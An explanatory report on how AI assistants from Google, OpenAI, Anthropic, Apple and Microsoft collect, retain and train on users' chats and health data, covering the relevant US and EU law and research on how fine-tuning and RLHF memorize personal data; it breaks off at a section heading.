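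*An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) explains that AICore has no direct internet access, so downloads such as new models have to pass through a separate open-source program. AICore handles each app's request separately and stores neither the prompt nor the result. It can exchange data with only a short list of system components, and Google can change that list only through a full operating system update.

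This design also lets the keyboard app show suggested replies without needing access to the conversation. Code in a protected part of the system reads the messages and uses Nano to generate the suggestions. The design offers less protection when an app uses Nano to summarize the user's notes, because the app already has the notes and AICore doesn't control where else it sends them.

Nano also has safety measures that don't require Google to collect users' chats. Google trains the model to avoid harmful outputs and includes safety examples when it adapts the model for a particular app. Filters then check both the prompt and the answer before the app receives a result. The drawback, as with Apple's private servers, is that Google gets no record of mistakes to learn from.

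### What the assistant collects

The assistant's current rules are in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, dated 13 October 2026, with answers to common questions that Google updated on 26 October. The data that Google collects includes:

- what the user says, types, uploads or shows to Gemini, including files, photos and shared screens
- call and message logs, contacts and the names of installed apps
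- screen content, and the text and address of a web page the user asks about
- emails, files, photos and other content from connected apps
- the user's general location, taken from the device, the internet address, or the home and work addresses in the Google Account
- Gemini's answers, its summaries of chats, its "personalised insights" about the user and the steps the model took to reach an answer
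- names of smart home devices and playlists
- cookies that keep the user logged in to websites, if Gemini browses on the user's behalf

Google makes location data less precise before saving it with a chat. The stored area is larger than three square kilometres and has at least 1,000 users, which makes it much harder to work out where someone lives or which clinic they visit. But Gemini can pass a precise location to Google Maps, which keeps data under its own rules. And if a user names the clinic in a question, the saved chat will still include the name.

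When Gemini operates an app to order food or book a taxi, it takes screenshots that can include anything visible in the app, even information the user didn't intend to share. If the user has turned on the Keep Activity setting, trained reviewers look at screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. Google advises against having Gemini operate apps for tasks that involve sensitive information.

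Like Siri and Alexa, Gemini can start by mistake. If it responds, Google treats what it picked up as a normal request. Google doesn't use audio recordings to improve its services unless the user opts in, but it does use transcripts when Keep Activity is on. A bystander's words may therefore be used in training even if the user hasn't opted in to sharing audio.

### Personal Intelligence and the inbox

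Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. It lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search together. It is off by default, and users choose which apps to connect, but they must have Keep Activity on. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, describes standing in line at a tyre shop and asking Gemini for the family minivan's license plate number, which it found in a photo.

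Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos often exceed, by orders of magnitude, the one million tokens (short pieces of text) that Gemini 3 can process at once. A retrieval system therefore searches for relevant items and combines them into a smaller context. If a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip, the system might retrieve the hotel booking, the flight's arrival time and past restaurant reservations.

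This process creates a lot of derived data, some of it about other people. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* explains that, depending on the user's settings, Google can infer from photos how the people in them are related to the user, and where the user has been by matching their face with locations and times. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini makes mistakes with such material and may, for example, confuse a mother with a grandmother or decide that a user likes heavy metal because they bought concert tickets for their brother. Gemini could similarly attribute a sister's illness to the user she emailed about it.

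Google says Gemini is meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them if the user asks. This limits what Gemini brings up in conversation, but not which emails a user's question can retrieve or what Google can train on afterwards.

At launch, Woodward wrote that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library" and gave prompts and responses as examples of what it does train on. Venkatachary's paper, published the same month, also lists the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini uses to answer prompts. According to Google's help page, if an email is brief or especially relevant to the question, "the summary may just be the email or file". Google has the same rule for AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine.

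A policy of not training "directly" on email still excludes some messages. Google doesn't feed whole inboxes into training, so an email that no request ever retrieves stays out. Someone with tens of thousands of emails might ask about only a few hundred. But those are likely to include the ones that matter most to them, and Gemini might use a short email, such as a two-line message from a hospital, in full.

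Google says it reduces the personal information in this material, or applies techniques such as differential privacy, before training on it. Woodward says the aim is to teach Gemini that it can locate a license plate number when someone asks, without teaching it the number. Software can recognize a plate number fairly easily, but a diagnosis is harder to remove because it may be the whole point of the excerpt. Google doesn't give a value of ε for this use of differential privacy or an error rate for its filters.

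The rules also depend on where the user asks the question. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* promises that the Gemini features in these apps don't use people's content to train generative models. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* promises that Google won't use personal data in Google Photos to train generative models outside Photos. A person who asks Gemini inside Gmail to summarize an email therefore gets a stronger promise than someone who asks the Gemini app to summarize the same email.

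These differences have led people to both overstate and understate what Google trains on. In November 2025, the blogger Dave Jones claimed in a widely shared post that Google had automatically opted Gmail users in to AI training on their messages. TechSpot reported that Google denied this. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, later made the opposite mistake when it told readers that Google doesn't train on information that Personal Intelligence looks up in an inbox, which Google's help page contradicts.

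### An email about a biopsy under three settings

A hospital emails a man to tell him that his biopsy found melanoma and that a surgeon can see him on Tuesday. He asks Gemini to explain the result and suggest questions for the surgeon. The table shows how Google's rules apply to his request.

| | Keep Activity on | Keep Activity off | Keep Activity off, feedback sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Gemini gets the email | It finds the email in connected Gmail, or he pastes it | He pastes it, uploads it or shows it on screen | The same as without feedback |
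| What Google may train generative models on | His prompt, the answer, and excerpts or summaries, possibly the whole email | None of the chat | His feedback and related chats from the last 24 hours, including the email |
| Who may read it | Reviewers who improve or protect the service, including contractors | Reviewers who protect the service | Specially trained teams that handle feedback, and reviewers who protect the service |
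| How long Google keeps it | 18 months by default, or up to three years for a copy that someone has reviewed | 72 hours, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons | Up to three years for reviewed feedback and the chats attached to it |

With Keep Activity on, he can change the automatic deletion period from 18 months to three or 36 months, or turn automatic deletion off. If he deletes the hospital's email from Gmail, Gemini's summary of it stays in his Gemini history, and Google may still train on the summary until he deletes the chat as well. If a reviewer has already read the chat, Google can keep the reviewed copy for up to three years, even after he deletes the chat. That copy is no longer linked to his account, so he can't delete it through his history.

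Before contractors see a chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account. For answers based on connected apps, Google also reduces the personal information. As with Siri recordings, disconnecting the account doesn't remove personal details from the text. The email may name the man, the hospital and the surgeon, and Google doesn't promise to remove every detail like these.

If Keep Activity is on, leaving Gmail unconnected may protect a user's email less than they expect, because Google trains on prompts, including any email text pasted into them. Screenshots and uploaded files can also go to reviewers.

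Turning Keep Activity off protects the user more, but Gemini then loses access to Gmail. Google still saves chats with the user's account for 72 hours and lets Gemini use the last 24 hours as context. Google promises not to train its AI models on these chats. It can still anonymize them and use the resulting data to improve its services, but it doesn't explain in the notice how it anonymizes them.

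Feedback can undo much of this protection. If the man discusses the diagnosis at breakfast and taps thumbs-down at lunch because Gemini gave him the wrong parking charge, Google may also collect the breakfast conversation, and it can use both to develop its machine-learning technology. Feedback from people with connected apps may also let reviewers see some of their actual Gmail inbox or photo library. Woodward's launch post asked users to tap thumbs-down when Gemini draws a wrong connection between unrelated topics, but did not mention that feedback may share this data.

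### Safety uses that remain

Keep Activity controls whether Google uses chats to improve its AI models. With the setting off, Google can still use chats to "help protect Google, our users and the public", and human reviewers may take part. The same is true of temporary chats. The stated purposes include finding fraud, investigating rule violations and recovering from system failures.

Google keeps some data for longer than 72 hours for security, to prevent fraud and abuse, and for legal reasons. It also keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, and the notice contains no exemption for chats reviewed for safety while Keep Activity was off. Google would probably delete the man's chat about melanoma after three days, but it might keep a chat longer if he asked how much of a sedative would be fatal.

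It's less clear whether these protective uses include training. In the notice's section on European and British data protection law, Google gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of using Gemini data to protect people from harm. Developers often update a classifier by training it on new examples. But Google also promises not to train its AI models on chats held with Keep Activity off, unless the user sends feedback. Google doesn't explain in the notice how these statements fit together. They could both be true if Google updates classifiers using only other people's chats, updates them without training, or means only generative models by "our AI models".

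Suspected abuse also removes some of the protections for data from connected apps. Google normally reduces personal information in this data before training on it, and separates the data from the user's account before contractors read it. Neither protection applies when Google is addressing abuse or harm, and reviewers may also look at the user's actual photos or emails. This makes sense when someone is using Gemini to plan a crime, since investigators may need to identify them. But a filter can also wrongly flag a parent's photo of a child's rash, and the parent would lose the same protections.

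### How OpenAI and Anthropic compare

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have similar exceptions. The table covers their personal plans, not their business products.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary chats | Yes, if Keep Activity is on | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Only if the user allows it |
| Feedback | Up to 24 hours of chats may train models, even with Keep Activity off | The whole conversation may train models, even after an opt-out | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
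| Chats flagged for safety | Human review; reviewed chats stay for up to three years | Staff or contractors may investigate; no fixed limit on keeping chats for security | Up to two years for the chat and seven for its safety scores |
| Deleted chats | Reviewed copies remain | Gone within 30 days, with security and legal exceptions | Gone from storage within 30 days, with safety and legal exceptions |

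Anthropic is the most explicit about training on flagged chats. *Is my data used for model training?* says that if Anthropic's systems flag a conversation for safety review, the company may use it to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user hasn't agreed to ordinary training. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps its automated systems' classification scores for seven years. The scores may outlast the chat's text by five years, and without the text it would be hard to check whether the flag was correct.

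Anthropic is stricter than Google about connected apps. It excludes the raw content of a connected service, such as Google Drive, from training and feedback data unless the content is copied into the conversation. This would exclude the hospital's original email. But Claude's answer is part of the conversation, so a reply explaining the melanoma result could still be used for training if the user had allowed training on their conversations.

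OpenAI turns training on by default for its Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Its Daybreak programme gives approved users access for more sensitive work. OpenAI may use their Daybreak sessions to improve its models even if they have opted out of training, because it wants to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. This doesn't apply to their other chats.

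OpenAI allows staff and contractors to read chats to investigate abuse, provide support, deal with legal matters or improve models, and opting out prevents only the last of these uses. Temporary chats don't train models, but OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat may also remain if the company has already removed identifying details and separated it from the account.

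### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

In May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to erase, according to Gross (2026) in *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the plaintiffs wanted chat records kept that might contain evidence.

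The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as many businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu plans. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, Lightcap (2025), then OpenAI's chief operating officer, called the demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. He said that OpenAI was storing the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

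Some users were angry to learn that their deleted chats still existed. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes one post about this that drew more than a million views. It also reports that OpenAI had been preserving temporary chats, which people may have chosen because they didn't want a lasting record.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under a preservation order ended on 26 September 2025, but that didn't mean every deleted chat was gone. In an October update, the company said it still held some data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. It had not given that data to the newspaper or the court. Gross reports that in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to disclose material in the case.

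Customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement weren't affected, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers. Gemini Nano has a similar advantage, since AICore keeps no record that Google could hand over. A promise to delete data after 72 hours or 30 days is weaker protection, because the company has the data until then and a court can order the company to keep it.

### Whether safety requires keeping chats

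OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* argues that training on people's conversations makes models more accurate and safer. Google says feedback similarly helps Gemini recognize and avoid unsafe requests. Google's reviewers also write better answers for the model to learn from. These benefits are plausible, since real requests include wording that developers wouldn't think of.

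A stronger reason to keep chats, at least for a short time, is that some misuse shows up only across several chats. A single request for a polite letter from a bank looks harmless, but two hundred requests for the same letter, each with a different customer's name, look like fraud. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI's existing safety systems for customers with zero retention check each interaction separately and may miss patterns that span several interactions.

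Critics object both to the amount of data and to how companies describe its use. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* examined Google's rules on summaries and excerpts and concluded that even this degree of separation didn't justify letting a model search personal data. Gross, who used to audit online platforms for a consultancy, describes reading a privacy policy mainly to find "the one sentence that quietly gives everything away". In Google's case, that could be the sentence about summaries, since a summary may be no different from the email itself.

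The safety argument supports keeping a flagged chat long enough to investigate it, and perhaps using it to correct the classifier that flagged it. It is a much weaker reason to train a general model on an ordinary email about a biopsy, or to collect a day's conversations because someone disliked one answer. The three companies' policies don't state how many chats their systems flag, how many of those flags are wrong, or how much accuracy the classifiers would lose with shorter retention. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge whether two years is necessary or three months would be enough.

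OpenAI's work suggests that companies may be able to detect patterns across chats without keeping the chats. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it says strengthens safeguards across several interactions and is compatible with zero retention. The preview is for business customers who use OpenAI's programming interface. A person with a personal ChatGPT plan who asks about a biopsy doesn't get zero retention, even in a temporary chat.

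## Health information: connected records and inferred conditions

Several assistants can now connect to a user's medical records and to the health data on their phone, so someone who wants help understanding a biopsy result no longer has to paste the hospital's email into a chatbot. iPhones keep health data in Apple Health, which gathers readings from watches and apps. On Android, Health Connect lets apps share such readings. An assistant may also infer an illness from data that isn't labeled as medical, such as a pharmacy receipt or a change in when someone sleeps.

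### Which assistants can read health data

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a limited group in January 2026 and replaced it in July with Health in ChatGPT, for users in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the product can read data from Apple Health and Health Connect, and records from supported American hospital systems. Data from a sleep ring or running app can also reach ChatGPT if it is shared with Apple Health or Health Connect.

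Microsoft has a similar product, Copilot Health, in preview for American adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365. According to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, it connects to wearables and finds medical records through HealthEx, a company whose network includes more than 50,000 US provider organizations.

Google has turned the Fitbit app into Google Health, which has an optional Health Coach built on Gemini models. Paying subscribers can let the Coach use their medical records. Android Authority reported that Google also offers a command-line tool that can pass more than 40 kinds of measurement to other companies' AI agents if the user permits it.

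Apple keeps more health data on the phone. Siri can read and log some Health app data, such as blood pressure, and Apple promises in *Turn Siri's access to your Health app data on or off* that this data doesn't leave the device to complete the request. But if Siri doesn't recognize that a request concerns the Health app, it sends any health details in the request to Apple's servers. Apple wrote these rules for iOS 17.2 and later and doesn't mention Siri AI in them.

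In September 2026 Apple announced a redesigned Health app, due later in the year, in which Apple Intelligence summarizes heart, sleep and menstrual cycle data. Apple said the app's camera-based movement tests run entirely on the device, but it didn't say where Apple Intelligence generates the summaries.

*Microsoft copilot health launch* (techyes, 2026) describes Amazon's Health AI service as compliant with HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. HIPAA does not apply to most products of this kind.

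### The benefits claimed

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), but their health information is often scattered across hospital websites, apps and watches. When users connect their records, ChatGPT can compare a new blood test with earlier ones, list what has changed since the last appointment or take an allergy into account when suggesting a restaurant. One early user with several overlapping conditions said ChatGPT had turned their medical history into a clear timeline and a summary to share with a physical therapist.

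Apple, by contrast, argues for telling people things they didn't ask about. Many people don't recognize perimenopause, the years of change before menopause, because symptoms can start long before the last period. The Health app can now notify users aged 40 and over if their logged cycles suggest perimenopause.

These benefits are plausible, especially for patients whose doctors use separate record systems, but the evidence for them is limited. OpenAI reports that physicians tested the product before release and that its GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks. That comparison doesn't measure the effect of connecting records, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much connected records improve answers or whether they lead to better care. Records can also be misleading, since a hospital may still list a drug that the patient stopped taking last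 year.

### How OpenAI loosened its terms

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so watch readings stored on an iPhone leave the phone once the user connects Apple Health. In under a year, OpenAI has twice changed what it promises to do with those readings.

The January version kept health conversations in their own space. In *What is ChatGPT Health?*, OpenAI promised that health information would never flow back into a user's main chats and that it would not train its foundation models on health chats, files or memories. In July OpenAI dropped the separate space. It had found that people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, and concluded that switching to it was an unnecessary step. Connected records became available throughout ChatGPT, although it would ask before using them unless the user chose otherwise.

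At that point OpenAI promised not to train on connected records or on any conversation that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose". By 19 November it had narrowed that promise. Under its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), the company does not train its foundation models on the synced data itself, but it may train on conversations that refer to the data and on content derived from it, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI says this will help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant.

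The conversation may repeat sensitive details from the record, as with Gemini's summaries of emails. OpenAI won't train on the man's synced pathology report, but it may train on a reply that explains his melanoma unless he turns off "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default.

The permission prompt has weakened too. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, connections made since September 2026 follow the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". The user now has to choose "Always ask" from the menu.

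Even when training is turned off, OpenAI uses health information to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and may disclose it to suppliers that provide safety monitoring. The notice does not say whether these suppliers train classifiers on it.

If a user disconnects a hospital from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days, but conversations about them remain until the user deletes those too. ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from synced records, but it can create them from conversations about the records, so a diagnosis could still end up in its memory.

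Some of this information is about other people. OpenAI invites users to add their family history, so a woman might record her mother's breast cancer or her brother's schizophrenia. She, not her relatives, controls the settings for whether that information is used in training.

### Google's and Microsoft's terms

Google's Health Coach is optional, but people who turn it on can't choose which categories of health data it can access. According to Google's *FAQs on privacy* (2026), it has access to all the health and activity data in the account, including predicted menstrual cycles and information about sexual health. Google needs separate consent before it collects some kinds of data, such as medical records.

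Google's training rules for the Coach are stricter than those for ordinary Gemini chats. It doesn't train its generative models on Coach conversations unless the user agrees to take part in research. Reviewers see conversations only from users who have given that consent or sent feedback. A user who reports a bad answer about sleep may also be sharing the related health data and activity logs with a reviewer. Google says it scans conversations for safety risks and violations of its rules without human readers.

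If people join the research programme, Google may also use their conversations, sensor readings and medical records to develop products and train AI models, after removing names and other direct identifiers. It may publish research data openly. Participants can withdraw at any time, but withdrawing does not remove their data from copies of public datasets that others have already downloaded.

| | Health in ChatGPT | Google Health Coach | Copilot Health |
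|---|---|---|---|
| Where health data sits | OpenAI holds a synced copy | Google holds it in the user's account | Microsoft reads connected data when needed but stores only chats and a health profile |
| Separation from other chats | Available across ChatGPT | Separate from the Gemini app | Separate from other Copilot chats |
| Training | Chats that use connected data, unless the user turns training off | Only if the user joins research | None |
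| Retention | Synced data goes within 30 days of disconnection; chats stay until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes it | 18 months for chats by default |

Copilot Health has the narrowest terms of the three. Users can delete all the health data it holds from one menu. Turning off a Google Health feature stops new use of the data, but Google keeps what it has already stored until the user deletes it separately. If the user shares health data with another Google service, that service's rules apply to the copy, and leaving Google Health doesn't delete it.

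Another company may hold the records. Google Health gets them from the supplier b.well, according to *Google Health*, a listing on the US government's Medicare website. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* named the same supplier in January.

### Inferring a condition from ordinary data

An assistant can still find signs of a health condition when a user refuses to connect any records. As with the fertility patient's calendar and email, ordinary items such as a receipt for folic acid, a search about nausea and a run of later mornings can point to a condition when the assistant combines them.

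Purchases that each reveal little can together suggest that someone is pregnant. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 women use an assistant and 20 of them are pregnant. This combination of purchases appears in the receipts of 18 of the 20, and of 49 of the other 980. If the assistant guessed that every woman with those purchases was pregnant, it would be right about 18 of 67 women, or 27%.

Suppose also that half of the pregnant women and 2% of the others have a regular clinic appointment in their calendars. A guess based on the calendar alone would be right about a third of the time. But if purchases and appointments are unrelated within each group, about nine pregnant women and one other woman would have both, so a guess based on both would be right nine times in ten. The assistant might then suggest a cot to the woman who isn't pregnant while her family is present.

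Language models make such inferences easier because nobody has to specify the clues in advance. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023), which began this line of research, used 520 public Reddit profiles. Human labellers estimated up to eight attributes for each profile's author: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The labellers could search the web and see which forum a comment came from, while the models were given only the comments.

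GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched the labellers' answer about 85% of the time with its first guess and about 95% of the time with three guesses. In one example, it identified Melbourne from a writer's complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with the city. Commercial software for removing personal details helped only partly, as GPT-4 still got the location right more than half the time from the processed comments.

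The study provides limited evidence about health because none of the eight attributes was a medical condition. The answers counted as correct were mostly careful guesses by human labellers, and Staab and colleagues scored only those the labellers felt fairly sure of, which excludes commenters who revealed little about themselves. On the other hand, GPT-4 is now several generations old, and an assistant on a phone can draw on much more information than forum comments contain.

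Privacy promises about connected health records don't necessarily cover conditions inferred from a conversation. For example, if a user asks ChatGPT about tiredness and mentions a new prescription, the conversation uses no connected data, so the user's ordinary setting for model training applies.

### Why HIPAA usually doesn't apply

The privacy rules under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, apply only to certain organizations that handle health information. These are health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and "business associates", which are companies that handle patient data on behalf of the others.

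A hospital must therefore protect its copy of the biopsy report. If the patient has the hospital send a copy to an assistant, the assistant's maker is working for the patient, not the hospital, so HIPAA usually does not cover that copy. Google tells American users that medical records they import lose HIPAA's protection. Andrew Crawford, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that each company is left to set its own rules for such data.

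HIPAA can apply to some parts of a company's business and not others. OpenAI sells a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, which hospitals can use in compliance with HIPAA. Amazon owns One Medical, a chain of clinics that must follow HIPAA as a healthcare provider.

In the US, the FTC can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule covers many health apps that HIPAA doesn't. The FTC first enforced that rule in 2023, against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. According to the FTC, GoodRx had promised not to share health information with advertisers but sent details of users' medications and conditions to companies including Facebook and Google. The FTC also said that in 2019 GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as blood pressure medicine, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook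 to show them health advertisements.

GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty in a settlement with the FTC, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement banned it from sharing health data for advertising and required it to tell the companies that had received the data to delete it. Although no hacker was involved, the FTC treated the unauthorized sharing itself as a breach that GoodRx should have reported to its users.

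A case like this depends on a company having broken a promise, but companies can also change what they promise. The FTC warned in 2024 that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow AI training on data people had already provided could be unfair or deceptive. OpenAI's November notice doesn't specify whether the new training rule covers conversations from before the change.

### Washington State and the European Union

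Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, fills much of the gap that HIPAA leaves. It protects "consumer health data" no matter what kind of company holds it, and the definition expressly includes health information inferred from other data with algorithms or machine learning. If a shop scores its customers on how likely they are to be pregnant, those scores are covered, even if they are based only on purchases of vitamins and lotion.

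A company must get consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide something the person asked for. Sharing the data requires separate consent, and selling it requires signed authorization. People can also require a company to delete their data and to pass the deletion request on to anyone who received it. Residents can sue under the state's consumer protection law, whereas patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself.

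OpenAI acknowledges that some information in Health in ChatGPT may fall under this Washington law and a similar one in Nevada. The training setting is on by default, which may be hard to reconcile with Washington's requirement that consent be a clear, voluntary and specific act. Accepting general terms of use isn't enough, and leaving a default setting on doesn't seem to qualify either. OpenAI might argue that people consent when they connect their records, since the setup includes a privacy screen, or that improving the model is part of the service.

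The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category that companies may not process unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent to a stated purpose. A user's consent to have the assistant explain a blood test would not automatically allow the company to train a model on the explanation.

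The EU's highest court has interpreted the category of sensitive data broadly enough to include many inferences. In 2022 it held that information can qualify if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, in a case where the name of an official's partner could reveal sexual orientation. In 2024 it ruled that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data because they have a probable link to a person's health, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying it for someone else.

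This reading seems to cover an assistant that finds a pharmacy receipt in an inbox and concludes that the user has diabetes, even if the conclusion is wrong. It is less clear whether the receipt itself counts as health data when the assistant has only indexed it. Counting everything that might hint at illness could mean that ordinary email search requires explicit consent, while counting only stated conclusions would let a company hold all the evidence for a diagnosis and avoid the stricter rules by never recording the diagnosis.

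## What training and safety tuning do to personal data in a model

If a company trains a model on a conversation about someone's biopsy, usually nobody could find any trace of it in the model afterwards. But sometimes a model memorizes a passage and can later reproduce it for a stranger. The risk depends on how the developer used the passage in training, and further training on unrelated material can increase it by making memorized personal data easier to extract.

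### Measuring memorization

Some memorization is useful, since a model has to store the capital of France to answer a question about it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018; presented at a security conference in 2019) studied text that doesn't help a model do its job, such as one person's credit card number. The paper calls a trained model's potential to reveal such text unintended memorization. The models it tested were tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the measure it introduced, exposure.

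To measure exposure, a tester adds a made-up secret, known as a canary, to the training data. After training, the tester has the model score the likelihood of every possible version of the secret and notes where the true one ranks. Then

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

Suppose the training data includes a text message with the four-digit code for a gate. There are 10,000 possible codes, and log₂ 10,000 is about 13.29. If the model has learned nothing about the code, the true one will typically rank near 5,000th, for an exposure of 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed by a thief who could query the model. If the code ranks 20th, the exposure is 13.29 − log₂ 20 = 8.97, and the thief would need 20 guesses instead of thousands. If it ranks first, the exposure reaches its maximum of 13.29.

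A secret can rank first without the model producing it in ordinary use. In one test, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates, but the number began with 2 and the model's most likely first digit was 0. A casual user would probably never have seen the number, but someone who knew how it began or searched systematically could have recovered it.

Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can memorize a single sentence in its training data. They added a sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. The model was smaller than its training data, so it could not have stored all of the text. They also had not trained it for too long. In a related test, memorization began after a single pass through the data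 and peaked when the model was performing best on new text.

They also ran the test on real secrets in the emails of Enron, an energy company whose messages a US regulator published during an investigation. They extracted three of ten credit card and social security numbers from models trained on individual employees' mail.

Tests on a commercial product, Google's Smart Compose, gave a more reassuring result. Smart Compose suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on millions of users' emails. The researchers planted random phrases in its training data between one and 10,000 times. A phrase that appeared once among a billion sequences had negligible exposure. Even after 10,000 appearances, exposure reached only 10, meaning the phrase was about 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative but still far too unlikely to extract. Google could use such results to limit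 how much the model learned from any small group of users. The finding doesn't apply to an assistant that a company fine-tunes on a few thousand chats, because each chat makes up a much larger share of the data.

### Secrets in the prompt and in the answer

An example for fine-tuning usually has a prompt and a target answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which in the usual method depends only on the answer:

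loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the next piece of the answer, and p is the probability the model gives it. If the answer contains a phone number that is also in the prompt, the model can reduce the loss by learning to copy from the prompt. If the number appears only in the answer, the model can reduce the loss only by storing the number in its parameters.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model with about 20 billion parameters on bank customers' questions, some of which included an invented name and a four-digit reference code. When the code was in both the prompt and the answer, median exposure was still below 1.2 after the code had appeared 64 times. When they redacted the code from the prompt but left it in the answer, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances.

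Careless redaction can make memorization worse. If a filter removes a surgeon's phone number from the user's email but misses it in the assistant's reply, it creates the kind of training example that models memorize most readily.

Exposure also depended on the rest of the training data. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every planted code appeared four times, but 13.29 when the researchers mixed in codes that appeared more often. Timing also affected exposure, in a direction that depended on the training schedule. Low exposure for one set of planted codes therefore doesn't show that users' real records are equally safe.

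Data that appears only in prompts is not entirely safe either. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, a task for which patients' and doctors' names were irrelevant. They then gave each model the text before a name and the name's first letter. Fine-tuning made names easier to extract from some models and harder to extract from others. A model with 1 billion parameters completed 91 names correctly, up from 25 before fine-tuning, though both totals covered only 15 different names. For a related model with 8 billion parameters, the number fell from 83 to 48.

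### RLHF, one stage at a time

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for safety tuning. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) traced planted text through RLHF's three stages: fine-tuning, training a reward model to predict people's preferences, and reinforcement learning. Their main model was the 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano-1, from a family of models that run locally on Android phones.

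The researchers had a larger Gemini model write 6,554 short programs. In 1,489 of them, they replaced a file's location with one of 100 invented paths that looked personal because they included a made-up employee's name and project. They used most of the other programs to test whether a model memorized ordinary lines of code.

Researchers gave the model the start of a program and compared its continuation with the original. A continuation counted as memorized if it was at least a 90% match and a control model that had never seen the program did not produce the same thing. The control was necessary because a competent coding model can guess many lines without memorizing them.

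In the first experiment, the fine-tuned model memorized 319 of about 3,560 ordinary programs, or 9%. After reinforcement learning on other data, between 43% and 47% of those 319 were still memorized. The personal-looking paths were more persistent in most runs. The fine-tuned model reproduced them in 54.8% of completions, and after reinforcement learning the rate was between 12.6% and 54.8%, depending on one setting. The claim in the paper's abstract that memorized examples mostly stay memorized is true of the paths in two of the three runs, but not of the ordinary code.

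Memorized text persists because reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model's parameters and includes no step to remove it. Unless the reward model scores a memorized line lower than the alternatives, training is unlikely to reduce the model's probability of producing that line.

Reward model training often uses the most sensitive data, since companies may collect ratings from users' own interactions. To isolate its effect, the researchers kept the planted programs out of fine-tuning and used them to train the reward model. The final model memorized 0.9% of the ordinary code and none of the paths. A model fine-tuned directly on the same programs memorized 17.6% of the code and reproduced the paths half the time.

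The reward model may have memorized much of the data, but it gives the main model only a score for each answer. To learn a file path from scores alone, the main model would have to produce something close to that path by chance and then receive a high score for it. Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the main model directly on the exact text.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, uses prompts but discards the original answers. In a test on code, the model had memorized less than 0.5% of the prompts even after 70 passes through the data. The rate stayed below 1% in tests with the larger Gemini Pro and with ordinary conversations.

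### The penalty for drifting
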